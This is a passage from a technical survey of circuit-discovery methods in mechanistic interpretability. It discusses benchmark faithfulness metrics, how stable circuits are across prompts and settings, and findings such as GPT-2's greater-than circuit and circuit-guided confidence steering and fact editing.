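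The minimality failures are easier to interpret. Shi and colleagues removed edges in order, starting with the least important. They could remove about half of the Greater-Than circuit's edges, and about 20% of the indirect-object circuit's, without making the circuits less faithful. The indirect-object circuit's faithfulness rose and fell as edges were removed, which they attribute to components such as the negative name movers. If half the edges in a reference circuit are unnecessary, a method that correctly leaves them out will appear to have missed half the circuit.

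These circuits are still far better than chance. Shi and colleagues compared them with random circuits built from paths between input and output. The indirect-object and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the induction and Docstring circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%.

Removing a circuit was a less reliable test than running it alone. Ablating each of the four circuits did more damage than ablating a random circuit of the same size drawn from the rest of the model. But on the indirect-object and Greater-Than tasks, corrupting the circuit moved the model further from its normal behaviour than corrupting the whole model did. This may be because corrupting only the circuit mixes signals from two prompts, whereas a fully corrupted run is coherent. Zero ablation didn't have this effect.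 Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge it by, especially with corrupted-input values.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Individual papers choose their own tasks, prompts and circuit sizes, which makes their results hard to compare. Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) in 2025 to standardise these choices. Its circuit track has four tasks:

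- indirect-object identification;
- addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits;
- multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, with the answer stated in the prompt;
- school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), divided into an easy set and a harder one.

The four open models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, Gemma-2 with 2 billion, and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. The benchmark uses a model on a task only if the model gets at least 75% of the answers right, so GPT-2 small appears only on the indirect-object task. Because faithfulness has no clear upper or lower limit, Mueller and colleagues also included a fifth model, from InterpBench, whose circuit is known.

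The benchmark scores a method at nine circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's edges. If $C_k$ is the circuit with a proportion $k$ of the edges and $f$ is its normalised faithfulness, the two scores are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk , \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|\,1 - f(C_k)\,\big|\,dk ,$$

which the benchmark approximates from the nine sizes. CPR stands for circuit performance ratio, and higher is better. CMD stands for circuit-model distance, and 0 is best.

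Mueller and colleagues split faithfulness into two metrics, CPR and CMD, because researchers use the word both for doing the task well and for reproducing what the model does, including its mistakes. If one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1 at every size, its CPR is 1 and its CMD is 0. If another method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.5 over half of the range of sizes and 1.5 over the other half, its CPR is also 1, but its CMD is 0.5.

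These integrals give little weight to small circuits. Circuits with up to 1% of the edges account for only 1% of the range, while those with more than 10% account for 90%. Yet researchers mostly want to study small circuits. Hanna and colleagues, for example, aimed for 1–2% of the edges. A method could be excellent at that size and still gain almost nothing on the benchmark.

### What a CPR above 1 means

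A CPR above 1 means that, averaged over all sizes, the circuits favor the right answer more strongly than the full model does. This happens when circuits leave out harmful edges. In the earlier example, dropping those edges raised the logit difference from 3 to 4, so the circuit's faithfulness is $4/3$ if the corrupted score is zero. A high CPR shows that a method separates helpful edges from harmful ones well, but not that its circuits describe the model accurately. If the circuits have a faithfulness of 2 at every size, their CPR is 2, but their CMD is 1, the same as if their faithfulness were 0 at every size.

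A method can still do well on both scores, because they can come from different circuits. Edin and colleagues say they followed the benchmark in ranking edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG has a CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03. No single set of circuits could have both, since an average faithfulness of 1.85 implies a CMD of at least 0.85.

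### Results from the 2025 shared task

Arad and colleagues ran a competition on the benchmark in 2025, and three teams submitted eight circuit-finding methods. The table shows scores from the easy and hard ends of the benchmark. The hybrid ensemble averages several gradient-based scores with trained gates. "n/a" means no result was reported.

| Method | CPR, GPT-2 small, indirect object | CMD, GPT-2 small, indirect object | CPR, Llama-3.1, harder science | CMD, Llama-3.1, harder science |
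|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 1.85 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 1.82 | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Exact edge patching | 2.30 | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Isolating Path Effects | 2.24 | 0.02 | n/a | n/a |
| EAP-IG with sign filtering and integer programming | 1.89 | 0.02 | n/a | n/a |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 | 0.03 | n/a | n/a |

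On the indirect-object task, CMD barely distinguishes the methods because they all score close to the best possible value, while random circuits score 0.75. CPR separates them more clearly, with the hybrid ensemble scoring about twice as high as EAP. The harder science questions leave more room for improvement, and the two measures rank the most popular methods differently there. EAP-IG with blended inputs has a higher CPR than plain EAP but a worse CMD.

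This disagreement extends beyond one task. Averaged over all eleven model-task combinations, EAP has a CMD of 0.075 and EAP-IG with blended inputs has 0.068. EAP-IG's advantage comes entirely from the indirect-object task in Qwen-2.5, where EAP scored 0.15 and EAP-IG 0.02. On the other ten, EAP is slightly ahead on average. So the extra gradients in EAP-IG seem to help mostly with finding circuits that do the task strongly, and much less with matching the full model.

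Better edge selection can also improve CPR without improving CMD. Nikankin and colleagues combined sign filtering with integer programming, which raised EAP-IG's CPR from 1.05 to 1.22 on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 but worsened its CMD from 0.14 to 0.45. The multiple-choice test set has only 50 questions, so small differences may be noise, but the change in CMD is large.

The methods rank differently again on the model with a known circuit, where the score is the area under the curve (AUC) for recovering the correct edges. EAP-IG with blended activations came first with 0.81, and plain EAP (0.73) did slightly better than EAP-IG with blended inputs (0.71). EAP also recovered the known edges better with average values than with corrupted-input values (0.78 against 0.73), although average values gave a worse CMD in all eleven other settings. One small trained model is too little evidence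 to say which test is right, but it shows that a method can produce more faithful circuits while doing no better at finding the correct edges.

Arad and colleagues conclude that no method is a clear winner and that the best one depends on the measure. Most submissions covered only a few settings, and the competition didn't measure running time. This makes it hard to tell whether an ensemble's higher CPR is worth the extra computation.

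### The best methods in 2026

The benchmark's leaderboard is still open, and newer papers report their own results on it. Of the methods with published scores in all eleven settings, GIM still has the best CPR but not the best CMD. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM separates helpful edges from harmful ones more accurately, which would improve CPR but not CMD, because CMD doesn't use the signs of the scores.

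GIM's lead over the hybrid ensemble is less certain. Edin and colleagues report public test set scores of 2.24 for GIM and 2.23 for the ensemble on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. The ensemble's score of 2.43 comes from the competition's private test set, so a difference of 0.2 between scores in two papers may not be meaningful. On Qwen-2.5, GIM leads by more, scoring 2.02 against 1.88 on indirect objects and 2.47 against 1.22 on multiple-choice questions.

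The newest methods have little or no advantage over the older ones in matching the full model. Even RelP, which had a better CMD than EAP on the harder science questions, only tied with it on average.

*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) shows how misleading CPR can be without CMD. It uses circuits made of whole nodes to compare MAttr with JunTALearner, a method designed to account for interactions between components. MAttr had the higher CPR, but mostly because its circuits overshot the full model. Summed over twelve settings (counting addition and subtraction separately), $1 - \text{CMD}$ was 9.1 for JunTALearner and 1.0 for MAttr, which gives average CMDs of 0.24 and 0.92. Random edge circuits in the 2025 competition had CMDs between 0.68 and 0.75, so MAttr's circuits appear to match the full model less closely than random ones.

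## How much circuits change with the data, the prompts and the settings

Benchmark scores usually describe circuits from a single run of each method. If a second run on slightly different prompts found different edges, the first circuit would be a poor guide to how the model works, even if it was faithful. In repeated searches with different prompts and settings, the edges often change a lot. Researchers disagree about how much this matters, because circuits with different edges may still carry out the same computation.

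### Resampling the prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied EAP and its variants on three familiar tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. When they patched every edge of GPT-2 small exactly, one prompt at a time, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. The standard deviation of EAP's estimates was often larger than their mean, so the approximation adds noise to effects that already vary.

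These methods average each edge's score over many prompts, so variation between prompts doesn't by itself make a circuit unreliable. If the standard deviation of an edge's score equals its mean, averaging over 100 prompts gives a standard error of a tenth of the mean. But every circuit has a cutoff, and if many edges score close to it, small errors determine which of them are included.

Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets from the original by sampling prompts with replacement (bootstrapping). They ran EAP-IG on each dataset and compared the circuits in pairs using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The average was 0.56, which for two circuits of 100 edges means about 72 edges in common. Newly generated datasets gave an average of 0.79 and paraphrased prompts 0.80, or about 89 edges in common. The table also shows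 how often the circuits gave a different answer from the full model.

| Model and task | Overlap, resampled | Overlap, new data | Different answer, resampled | Different answer, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 0.67 | 0.88 | 11% | 3% |
| GPT-2 small, subject-verb agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | 8% | 6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, indirect object | 0.39 | 0.86 | 66% | 15% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Greater-Than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 21% | 24% |
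| Llama-3.2-1B, subject-verb agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | 80% | 77% |

Resampling old prompts changed the circuits more than using new ones, which is odd. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts. But using new prompts also introduces sampling noise. On the indirect-object task, the Llama circuits' outputs also differed from the model's far more often in the resampling experiment, so something else may have varied between the two experiments, such as the size of the circuits.

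The Llama results are also weak evidence about how much working circuits change. A circuit that gives a different answer from the model on 66% or 80% of prompts hasn't captured the model's behaviour, so changes in its edges are less surprising.

### Changing the settings

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and changed the method's settings. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, they compared the circuit from each of seven configurations with the median circuit of the seven. The lowest overlap was 0.07 on the indirect-object task and 0.09 on Greater-Than.

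These circuits were tiny, which makes the overlaps look worse. The overlap of 0.07 is between circuits of nine and six edges that share one edge. The overlap of 0.09 is between circuits of ten and 28 edges that share three. Even if the larger circuit had contained all ten edges of the smaller one, their overlap would have been only 0.36.

Across 330 Greater-Than circuits found in GPT-2 small with many different settings, only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges ever appeared. The edge from the eleventh MLP to the output was in 92% of the circuits, but fewer than ten edges were in more than 80%. The circuits therefore all draw from about 1.4% of the model's edges, but which of these they include varies with the settings. This would fit a stable core surrounded by weaker edges that appear only under some settings, a possibility that Méloux and colleagues raise.

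They recommend repeating the search on at least 100 bootstrap samples and reporting the average overlap and how much the circuits' error rate varies. They tentatively suggest a minimum overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable. Only one of the five circuits in the table meets this threshold under resampling. They also recommend varying the settings and the strength of the corruption, and reporting when a mechanism appears under only one choice. Since the Jaccard index counts every edge equally, it would also help to report how often each edge appears.

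### How the test affects the score

Faithfulness scores depend on the details of the test as well as on the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. They then retested Wang and colleagues' indirect-object circuit, which had originally retained 87% of the model's logit difference, and changed several choices:

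- Ablating the edges outside the circuit gave much higher scores than ablating the heads outside it. When they ablated edges and took token positions into account, the median score was well over 100%, although this version best matches the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed.
- Corrupted-input values gave lower scores than averages, though the difference was statistically significant only for heads.
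- Ablating at every token position lowered the score, and taking the averages over more prompts raised it.
- The circuit scored higher on prompts that name the giver first.

The score also depends on whether averaging comes before or after dividing. If the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2, dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 80%, while averaging the two prompts' percentages, 50% and 200%, gives 125%. Wang and colleagues used the first method. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Some single-prompt scores reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model's own logit difference is close to zero.

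Miller and colleagues also re-examined the two compiled models on which ACDC had done well only with zero ablation. In the model that counts "x" tokens, an edge that carries only position information belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, but not when activations are replaced with corrupted values. When they defined the correct circuits as the edges needed under corrupted values, ACDC and two other methods recovered them perfectly. They conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is defined only once the researcher also specifies the ablation and the measure. Zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the circuit to include the decision to output a name, while mean ablation suits one who wants only the choice between names.

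In 2025, Mueller and colleagues' benchmark standardized most of these choices, which made scores comparable but did not settle which choices are right. In 2026, Makou and colleagues measured the effect of one of these choices on a set of edges in Pythia-1.4B. Accuracy was 12% when they kept only those edges and about 97% when they kept every outgoing edge of the same components. A researcher who finds a circuit of edges but tests it by component can therefore greatly overestimate how well it works.

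### Many circuits can pass the same tests

More data would reduce sampling noise, but there might still be no single circuit to find. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would determine it uniquely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether circuits are identifiable, using networks small enough to check every possibility.

Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible subnetwork alone, and 85 computed XOR correctly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate, since XOR can be broken down in different ways, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". On average, each of the 85 circuits had 536 readings that fitted its activations.

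They also searched in the other direction, starting from two possible algorithms and looking for neurons that could implement them. Neurons matched an algorithm perfectly if swapping their values between inputs changed the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to about 910,000, and no network had exactly one reading. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left fewer neurons free. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

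These counts overstate the number of distinct circuits. A subnetwork passed if it gave the right answers, even with connections it didn't need, so many of the 85 circuits may be larger versions of one another. Requiring minimal circuits would remove the larger versions, but Méloux and colleagues report that selecting for sparsity still did not identify a single explanation. They accept that toy networks may differ from language models, and note that uniqueness may not matter to someone who only wants an explanation for predicting and controlling the model's behaviour.

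### Different edges, one mechanism

Makou and colleagues argue that different edge sets can implement the same mechanism. In their copying task, the model sees five tokens, a target token, ten other tokens and then the first five again. It must then produce the target. They divided the vocabulary into four bands by token frequency in the training data. For each of five Pythia models, they ran ACDC three times on each band and on a mixed control, with new samples of tokens each time. This produced 75 circuits.

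The circuits seemed to differ by band. In Pythia-1.4B, the average overlap was 0.385 between two circuits from the same band and 0.366 between two from different bands. The gap was small in every model, but statistically reliable. A researcher who compared only edges might conclude that the model copies rare and common words differently.

Several results count against that conclusion:

- Only 21% to 27% of the edges in Pythia-1.4B appeared in all three circuits for the same band. Yet in all five models, circuits were on average about as accurate on each other's samples as on their own.
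- The edges found in all five conditions were not enough to do the task well. In the four larger models, adding those found in at least three conditions closed 99% or more of the gap to the full circuit, and edges unique to one band added almost nothing.
- The previous-token and induction heads that do the copying were almost entirely in the part common to all conditions.
- Swapping internal activations between bands showed that the representations were interchangeable.

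The tests can also detect real differences. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. In six models where separate ablations had confirmed two different mechanisms, the same procedure found circuits that differed in both edges and behaviour.

Makou and colleagues also report that band-specific edges helped other bands 81% to 97% as much as their own, but this result is weaker than it looks. In every model, the gain on the edges' own band equals the whole gap between the common core and the full circuit, so the test seems to have added every edge outside the core, including many that most bands share. Circuits were also not fully interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for common tokens were 72% accurate on rare ones, while circuits for rare tokens were 92% accurate on common ones. Makou and colleagues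 attribute this difference to the rare-token circuits being larger, and the pattern didn't hold for subject-verb agreement.

Both sides can be right, because they answer partly different questions. The Pythia results confirm that edge sets are not unique in real language models and give good evidence that the variation between runs is mostly harmless on this task. They don't address the other half of the identifiability argument, that a single circuit may fit several algorithms. Running the search several times and keeping the edges that most runs select raised accuracy by about five percentage points in Makou and colleagues' experiments, so it is worth doing for anyone who needs a circuit.

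### The same components for every task

A circuit can be stable and still reveal little about its task. Li and Subramani tested this on six tasks in five models. For each task, they built a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts from the highest-scoring 10% of heads and MLPs. They then defined the task's circuit as the components selected for at least half of the prompts. They also repeated the procedure with individual MLP neurons.

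Consistency was measured as the share of each prompt's circuit that belonged to the task's circuit. Specificity was tested by removing a task's own circuit, then the other tasks' circuits, and comparing the loss of accuracy.

| Units and method | Share of prompt's circuit in task's circuit | Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
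| Heads and MLPs, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of attention heads and MLPs were consistent across prompts but barely specific to their task. With EAP-IG, removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as removing that task's own circuit. Neuron circuits were specific to their task, but few neurons recurred from prompt to prompt. In Gemma-2-2B, features from sparse autoencoders, which split activations into a larger set of rarely active parts, behaved much like neurons.

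Most components shared across circuits are whole MLPs. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components that appeared in all six EAP-IG circuits were MLPs. Removing a whole MLP blocks everything it does, so damage to unrelated tasks is not surprising. Addition was a partial exception, since removing the components unique to its circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition but only 25% on the other tasks.

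Li and Subramani selected nodes, so their result doesn't transfer directly to circuits of edges. Two tasks could use the same MLP through different edges. Still, finding that two circuits contain the same MLPs is weak evidence that the tasks share an algorithm.

### Ranking components from paraphrases

Some of the variation between circuits comes from the choice of corrupted prompts. *Beyond Patching* proposes a method that ranks components without them. Spectral Circuit Analysis (SCA) looks for what the gradients of many sentences have in common. It has three steps:

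1. Take 100 examples of the task, each with five paraphrases. Compute the gradient of the task loss with respect to the model's weights, and average it over the paraphrases. What depends only on the wording should partly cancel out.
2. Group the weights by layer and by type (attention or MLP). In each group, apply singular value decomposition to the 100 gradients, which finds the few directions that account for most of them. Keep enough directions to cover 95% of the gradients' total squared length.
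3. Score each component $u$ by

$$I(u) = \left\| \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat g_i \right\| \times \frac{\|U_u\|^2}{d_u} .$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples and $\hat g_i$ is the group's gradient for example $i$, scaled to length 1. $U_u$ is the part of the retained directions that falls on the component's weights, and $d_u$ is the number of those weights. The first factor measures how closely the gradients align across examples. It is 1 if all the gradients point the same way and 0.71 for two gradients at right angles. The second factor is the component's share of the retained directions, adjusted for its number of weights.

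The method still needs a chosen wrong answer when the loss is a logit difference. It ranks heads and MLP weight matrices rather than edges, so it doesn't produce a circuit of connections. For heads, it uses only the value and output weights and ignores the weights that determine where the head attends.

*Beyond Patching* compares SCA with EAP, EAP-IG and EAP-IG with KL divergence by corrupting the highest-ranked heads and measuring how quickly task performance falls as more heads are corrupted. The test itself uses corrupted prompts. In GPT-2 small, SCA's top ten heads did better than those of all three EAP methods on four of the twelve tasks, including naming a capital's country. On three others, including gendered pronouns, SCA needed 20 to 40 heads to remove about 80% of the effect, while both versions of EAP-IG needed 5 to 15.

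On the indirect-object task, SCA's top ten heads were all in Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit, as were EAP-IG's. Further down the ranking SCA did worse, because it missed induction and duplicate-token heads. Its mean average precision was 0.69, while the three EAP methods scored between 0.86 and 0.89. This measure is 1 when all 26 known heads come first and about 0.18 by chance. In Pythia-160M, SCA did about as well as the EAP methods on six of the twelve tasks.

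SCA therefore suits tasks for which matched corrupted prompts are hard to write, but EAP-IG with KL divergence is usually better when they are available. It is less clear whether SCA is more consistent. On every task, gradients for paraphrases of the same example were closer together than gradients for different examples, although on one task about coloured objects the average distance between paraphrases was still 81% of that between different examples. This supports the idea behind the method, but the main comparisons measure how well a ranking finds important heads. They don't test whether new paraphrases would produce the same ranking.

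*Beyond Patching* also uses the common directions to compare tasks. In GPT-2 small, a set of nine components helped on all twelve tasks, while a set of six indirect-object heads helped only on the indirect-object task. This suggests that some heads are more specific than Li and Subramani's results for whole circuits imply. The finding about general-purpose components did not replicate in Pythia-160M, where the equivalent set had no statistically significant effect on eleven of the twelve tasks.

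## What edge methods have shown about language models

Researchers can still learn about a model from circuits that vary between runs, as long as experiments on the full model support their conclusions. The Greater-Than circuit in GPT-2 small is one of the most detailed examples. More recent studies have used edge scores to investigate why models generalise badly, overstate their confidence or fail to use an edited fact.

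### How GPT-2 small chooses a later year

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", varying the noun and the year. Across 10,000 prompts, the probability difference between valid and invalid endings averaged 81.7%. The corrupted prompts changed the last two digits of the start year to "01".

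Hanna, Liu and Variengien used path patching to work backwards from the output and found four MLPs and seven attention heads. With layers and heads numbered from zero, the MLPs are in layers 8 to 11, and the heads are 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11 and 9.1. The heads attend from the last position in the prompt to the final two digits of the start year. To see what each component contributes, the researchers multiplied its output by the matrix the model uses to compute its logits, a technique called the logit lens. The heads raised the logit of the start year more than that of any other token. They therefore seem to copy "32" to the end of the sentence, and the MLPs do the comparison.

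| MLP | Effect on the logits | Loss from patching its direct path | Loss from patching its paths through later MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Mainly affects the start year | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | Raises later years | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | Raises later years | 56% | 16% |
| 11 | Raises roughly the next 50 years | n/a | none, as it is the last MLP |

No single neuron in these MLPs can do the comparison. If neuron $i$ has activation $a_i(s)$ for start year $s$, and adds $w_i(y)$ to the logit of year $y$ for each unit of activation, the MLP's total contribution is

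$$\sum_i a_i(s)\, w_i(y) .$$

The start year changes the size of each neuron's contribution but not the relative weights the neuron gives to different years. Producing a cutoff that moves with the start year therefore takes several neurons. In MLP 10, the summed contributions of the ten most important of the 3,072 neurons roughly produced this cutoff.

To check the circuit, the researchers gave clean input only to its paths and corrupted input to the rest of the model. The probability difference was 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's. When they did the reverse, the difference fell to −36.6%, meaning the model gave invalid years more probability than valid ones. The circuit therefore performs most of the computation, although Shi and colleagues later showed that about half its edges are unnecessary.

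It is less clear how the neurons come to have the right activations. The heads' outputs arrange the start years in numerical order, a plausible basis for the comparison, but removing the dimensions that held this order had little effect on the model's performance.

The same circuit works on some other prompts. It recovered 98.8% of performance on sentences about when something "started" and "ended", and 88.9% on price ranges. On a list of increasing years it recovered only 67.8%, but adding another MLP and two attention heads raised this to 90.3%.

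The circuit also explains some of the model's mistakes. If a prompt gives the year something ended and leaves the start year to be filled in, the answer should be an earlier year, but GPT-2 small uses the same circuit and predicts a later one. For "17YY is smaller than 17", where YY stands for two digits, the circuit would give a valid answer, but the model uses other components and repeats YY. Hanna, Liu and Variengien place the mechanism between memorisation and a general grasp of numbers. The MLPs could simply be storing which years come after which.

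### Do related tasks share a circuit?

In 2024, Hanna and colleagues tested this more systematically. They expanded their six original tasks with the price and list versions of Greater-Than and a reversed capitals task ("Albania, whose capital" → "Tirana"). For each task, they took the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 and ran it on the other tasks. They scaled the results so that a score of 1 means the circuit did as well as the target task's own circuit.

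| Tasks | Node overlap | Edge overlap | Cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of Greater-Than | 0.6 or more | about 0.4 | High both ways |
| Capital to country, country to capital | 0.6 or more | about 0.4 | High both ways |
| Hypernymy and capital to country | 0.58 | Much lower | 0.61 one way, 0.2 the other |
| Most other pairs | Usually lower, but at least 0.25 | Often 0.05–0.15 | Near zero |

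The sharing between the two capitals tasks is interesting because models trained only on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". GPT-2 small probably saw both directions in training and seems to retrieve them in similar ways.

The asymmetry between hypernymy and naming a capital's country is harder to interpret. Both tasks involve retrieving a property of a word, so their circuits could plausibly overlap. But the hypernymy circuit is much larger than the others, and it did moderately well even on subject-verb agreement and gender bias. Its size may explain much of the asymmetry.

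A circuit can also be faithful on two tasks because the data used to find it included both. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) ran EAP-IG on datasets that mixed two tasks equally. In GPT-2, the circuit for completing sequences had negative faithfulness on the indirect-object task, but the circuit found from the mixed data scored 0.63 on both. Finding one faithful circuit for a varied dataset is therefore weak evidence that the model uses one mechanism throughout.

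### Why edges separate tasks more sharply than nodes

Much of the overlap in nodes could arise by chance. GPT-2 small has only 158 nodes, and a circuit with a few hundred edges can include a large share of them. Two circuits that each contain a random half of the nodes have an expected overlap of about 0.33, compared with about 0.01 for two circuits that each contain a random 2% of the edges.

Comparing circuits only by their nodes also misses differences in how components connect. Suppose one task uses the edges from A to C and from B to D, while another uses those from A to D and from B to C. The tasks share all their nodes but none of their edges, so the node overlap is 1 and the edge overlap is 0. Something similar seems to happen in Gemma-3-12B. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studies language models that grade text, found that node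 overlap between tasks was well above edge overlap at every circuit size.

However, low edge overlap doesn't prove that two tasks use different mechanisms. *Judge Circuits* also found that the top 200 edges overlapped less in larger models, even though node overlap stayed high. The paper suggests that larger models spread a computation over many equivalent routes. Fixing the limit at 200 edges may also reduce overlap, since 200 edges are a smaller share of a larger graph. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) measures edge overlap and cross-task faithfulness separately, because a circuit for one task may support another even when the two tasks' circuits share few edges.

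### Circuit stability and generalisation

If a model solves every version of a problem in the same way, its circuits for those versions should be similar. Sun (2025) used this idea in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* to study why models do well on some versions and badly on others. Sun kept the EAP-IG score of every edge, which avoids choosing a cutoff, and compared circuits by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rank the edges identically.

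The first test used Gemma-2-2B and sums of two numbers with one to eight digits each, which gives 64 combinations of lengths. Linking combinations whose circuits had a correlation of at least 0.6 produced about five groups. Sums with a longer first number were in a different group from sums with a longer second number, although $a + b = b + a$. Swapping the two lengths sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, and the model generally did better when the longer number came first. The number of groups depends heavily on the cutoff, and at 0.4 all 64 combinations merge into one.

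Sun also tested phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on Boolean expressions. Adding parentheses to an expression that contains only "not" and a truth value doesn't change the answer, but it significantly changed the circuit and reduced performance by 40%. When expressions also contained "and", parentheses again changed the circuit, but performance was stable. Sun considers this change appropriate, because parentheses can alter the order of evaluation in these expressions. This is reasonable, but stability is hard to use as a general predictor if a change in the circuit can count as a failure or a success depending on the task.

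Prompting Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to reason step by step made their circuits more similar across five random subsets of sports questions. Because the subsets were random, this test mostly measures sampling noise. The longer answers may have reduced that noise by giving each edge score more tokens to average over.

This evidence is correlational. Sun did not alter a circuit to see whether generalisation would improve, so a single weakness could be causing both the unstable circuits and the errors.

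### Where inflated confidence comes from

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, intervened on the components they found. They asked Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B factual questions, then asked each model to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 99. For questions the model got wrong, the clean prompt kept its wrong answer and the corrupted prompt replaced it with the correct one. As the output measure, they used the average logit of six high confidence ratings minus the average logit of six low ones.

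Zhao and colleagues searched for the circuit using only cases where inserting the correct answer sharply lowered the model's confidence. This isolates a strong signal, but the signal may partly reflect whether the model would have given that answer. Their own controls support this possibility, since the circuit responded to the stated answer largely regardless of whether it was correct.

EAP-IG found a compact circuit in both models. The top 3,000 edges, less than 0.6% of the total, retained at least 70% of the effect, and removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of the confidence measure. In Qwen, the highest-scoring components were mostly MLPs in the later layers, and eight of the top ten recurred across all three datasets. Llama's highest-scoring components were a mixture of MLPs and attention heads.

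Patching components one at a time confirmed that several later MLPs and heads matter, but patching some early MLPs in Llama had no effect despite their high edge scores. Zhao and colleagues conclude that these MLPs only relay the signal. However, they patched only the last position of the prompt, so they would have missed any effect the early MLPs may have at the position of the answer, where the two prompts differ.

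They then tried to correct the models' confidence by steering the top ten components. For each component, they computed the average difference between its clean and corrupted outputs and subtracted a fraction of it while the model rated its confidence. Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama. It also fell from 0.647 to 0.068 in a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen. Improvements were smaller on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, at about 33% for Qwen and 57% for Llama.

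These results are good evidence that the components affect stated confidence, but low calibration error doesn't mean the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that is right 20% of the time and always states 20% confidence has a calibration error of zero. The Brier score, the mean squared error of the confidence ratings, helps detect this problem. For Llama, increasing the steering strength from 0.5 to 0.6 reduced calibration error from 0.063 to 0.020 but worsened the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. The stronger setting probably removed some useful information along with the overconfidence.

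### Editing a fact along its circuit

Knowledge-editing methods can change a fact in a model without changing the conclusions that depend on it. For example, the edited model may name the new prime minister correctly but still give the old one's party. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* uses circuits to choose which weights to edit. It runs EAP-IG on a question that links several facts, such as who is head of state of the country where Fernando Santos is a citizen. The corrupted prompt replaces Santos with Lionel Messi. The method keeps the several thousand highest-scoring edges and trains small LoRA updates only to the weight matrices that those edges connect.

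The table gives accuracy on questions that need two to four facts, including the edited one. CaKE is an earlier method that trains the model on extra multi-step questions.

| Model | LoRA without a circuit | CaKE | Circuit-guided LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) | 24.1% | 35.0% | 50.4% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 25.6% | 40.5% | 49.0% |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 9.8% | 56.3% | 59.3% |

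Circuit-guided editing did best in all three models, but its lead over CaKE fell from 15 percentage points in the smallest to three in the largest. GPT-2 Large was better at recalling the edited fact directly when edited with CaKE (71.7% against 64.9%). Since the circuit comes from a multi-step question, using the method requires knowing in advance how the edited fact will connect to others. The edges are used only to select whole matrices to edit, so the edit is much less precise than the circuit.

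A separate patching experiment in GPT-2 Large supports the idea that the model uses more than the stored fact to answer these questions. Across 100 cases, patching some heads mainly restored the intermediate answer, such as the country, while patching others mainly restored the final one. The first group tended to be in earlier layers. An edit based only on where the model stores a single fact could therefore miss components that use the fact later.

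### Small models and short answers

Nearly all of these results come from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The Greater-Than and cross-task experiments used GPT-2 small, and the largest models in this literature include Gemma-3-12B and CodeLlama-13B. Companies generally don't publish the sizes of their leading systems, but a model with a trillion parameters would be about 77 times the size of CodeLlama-13B.

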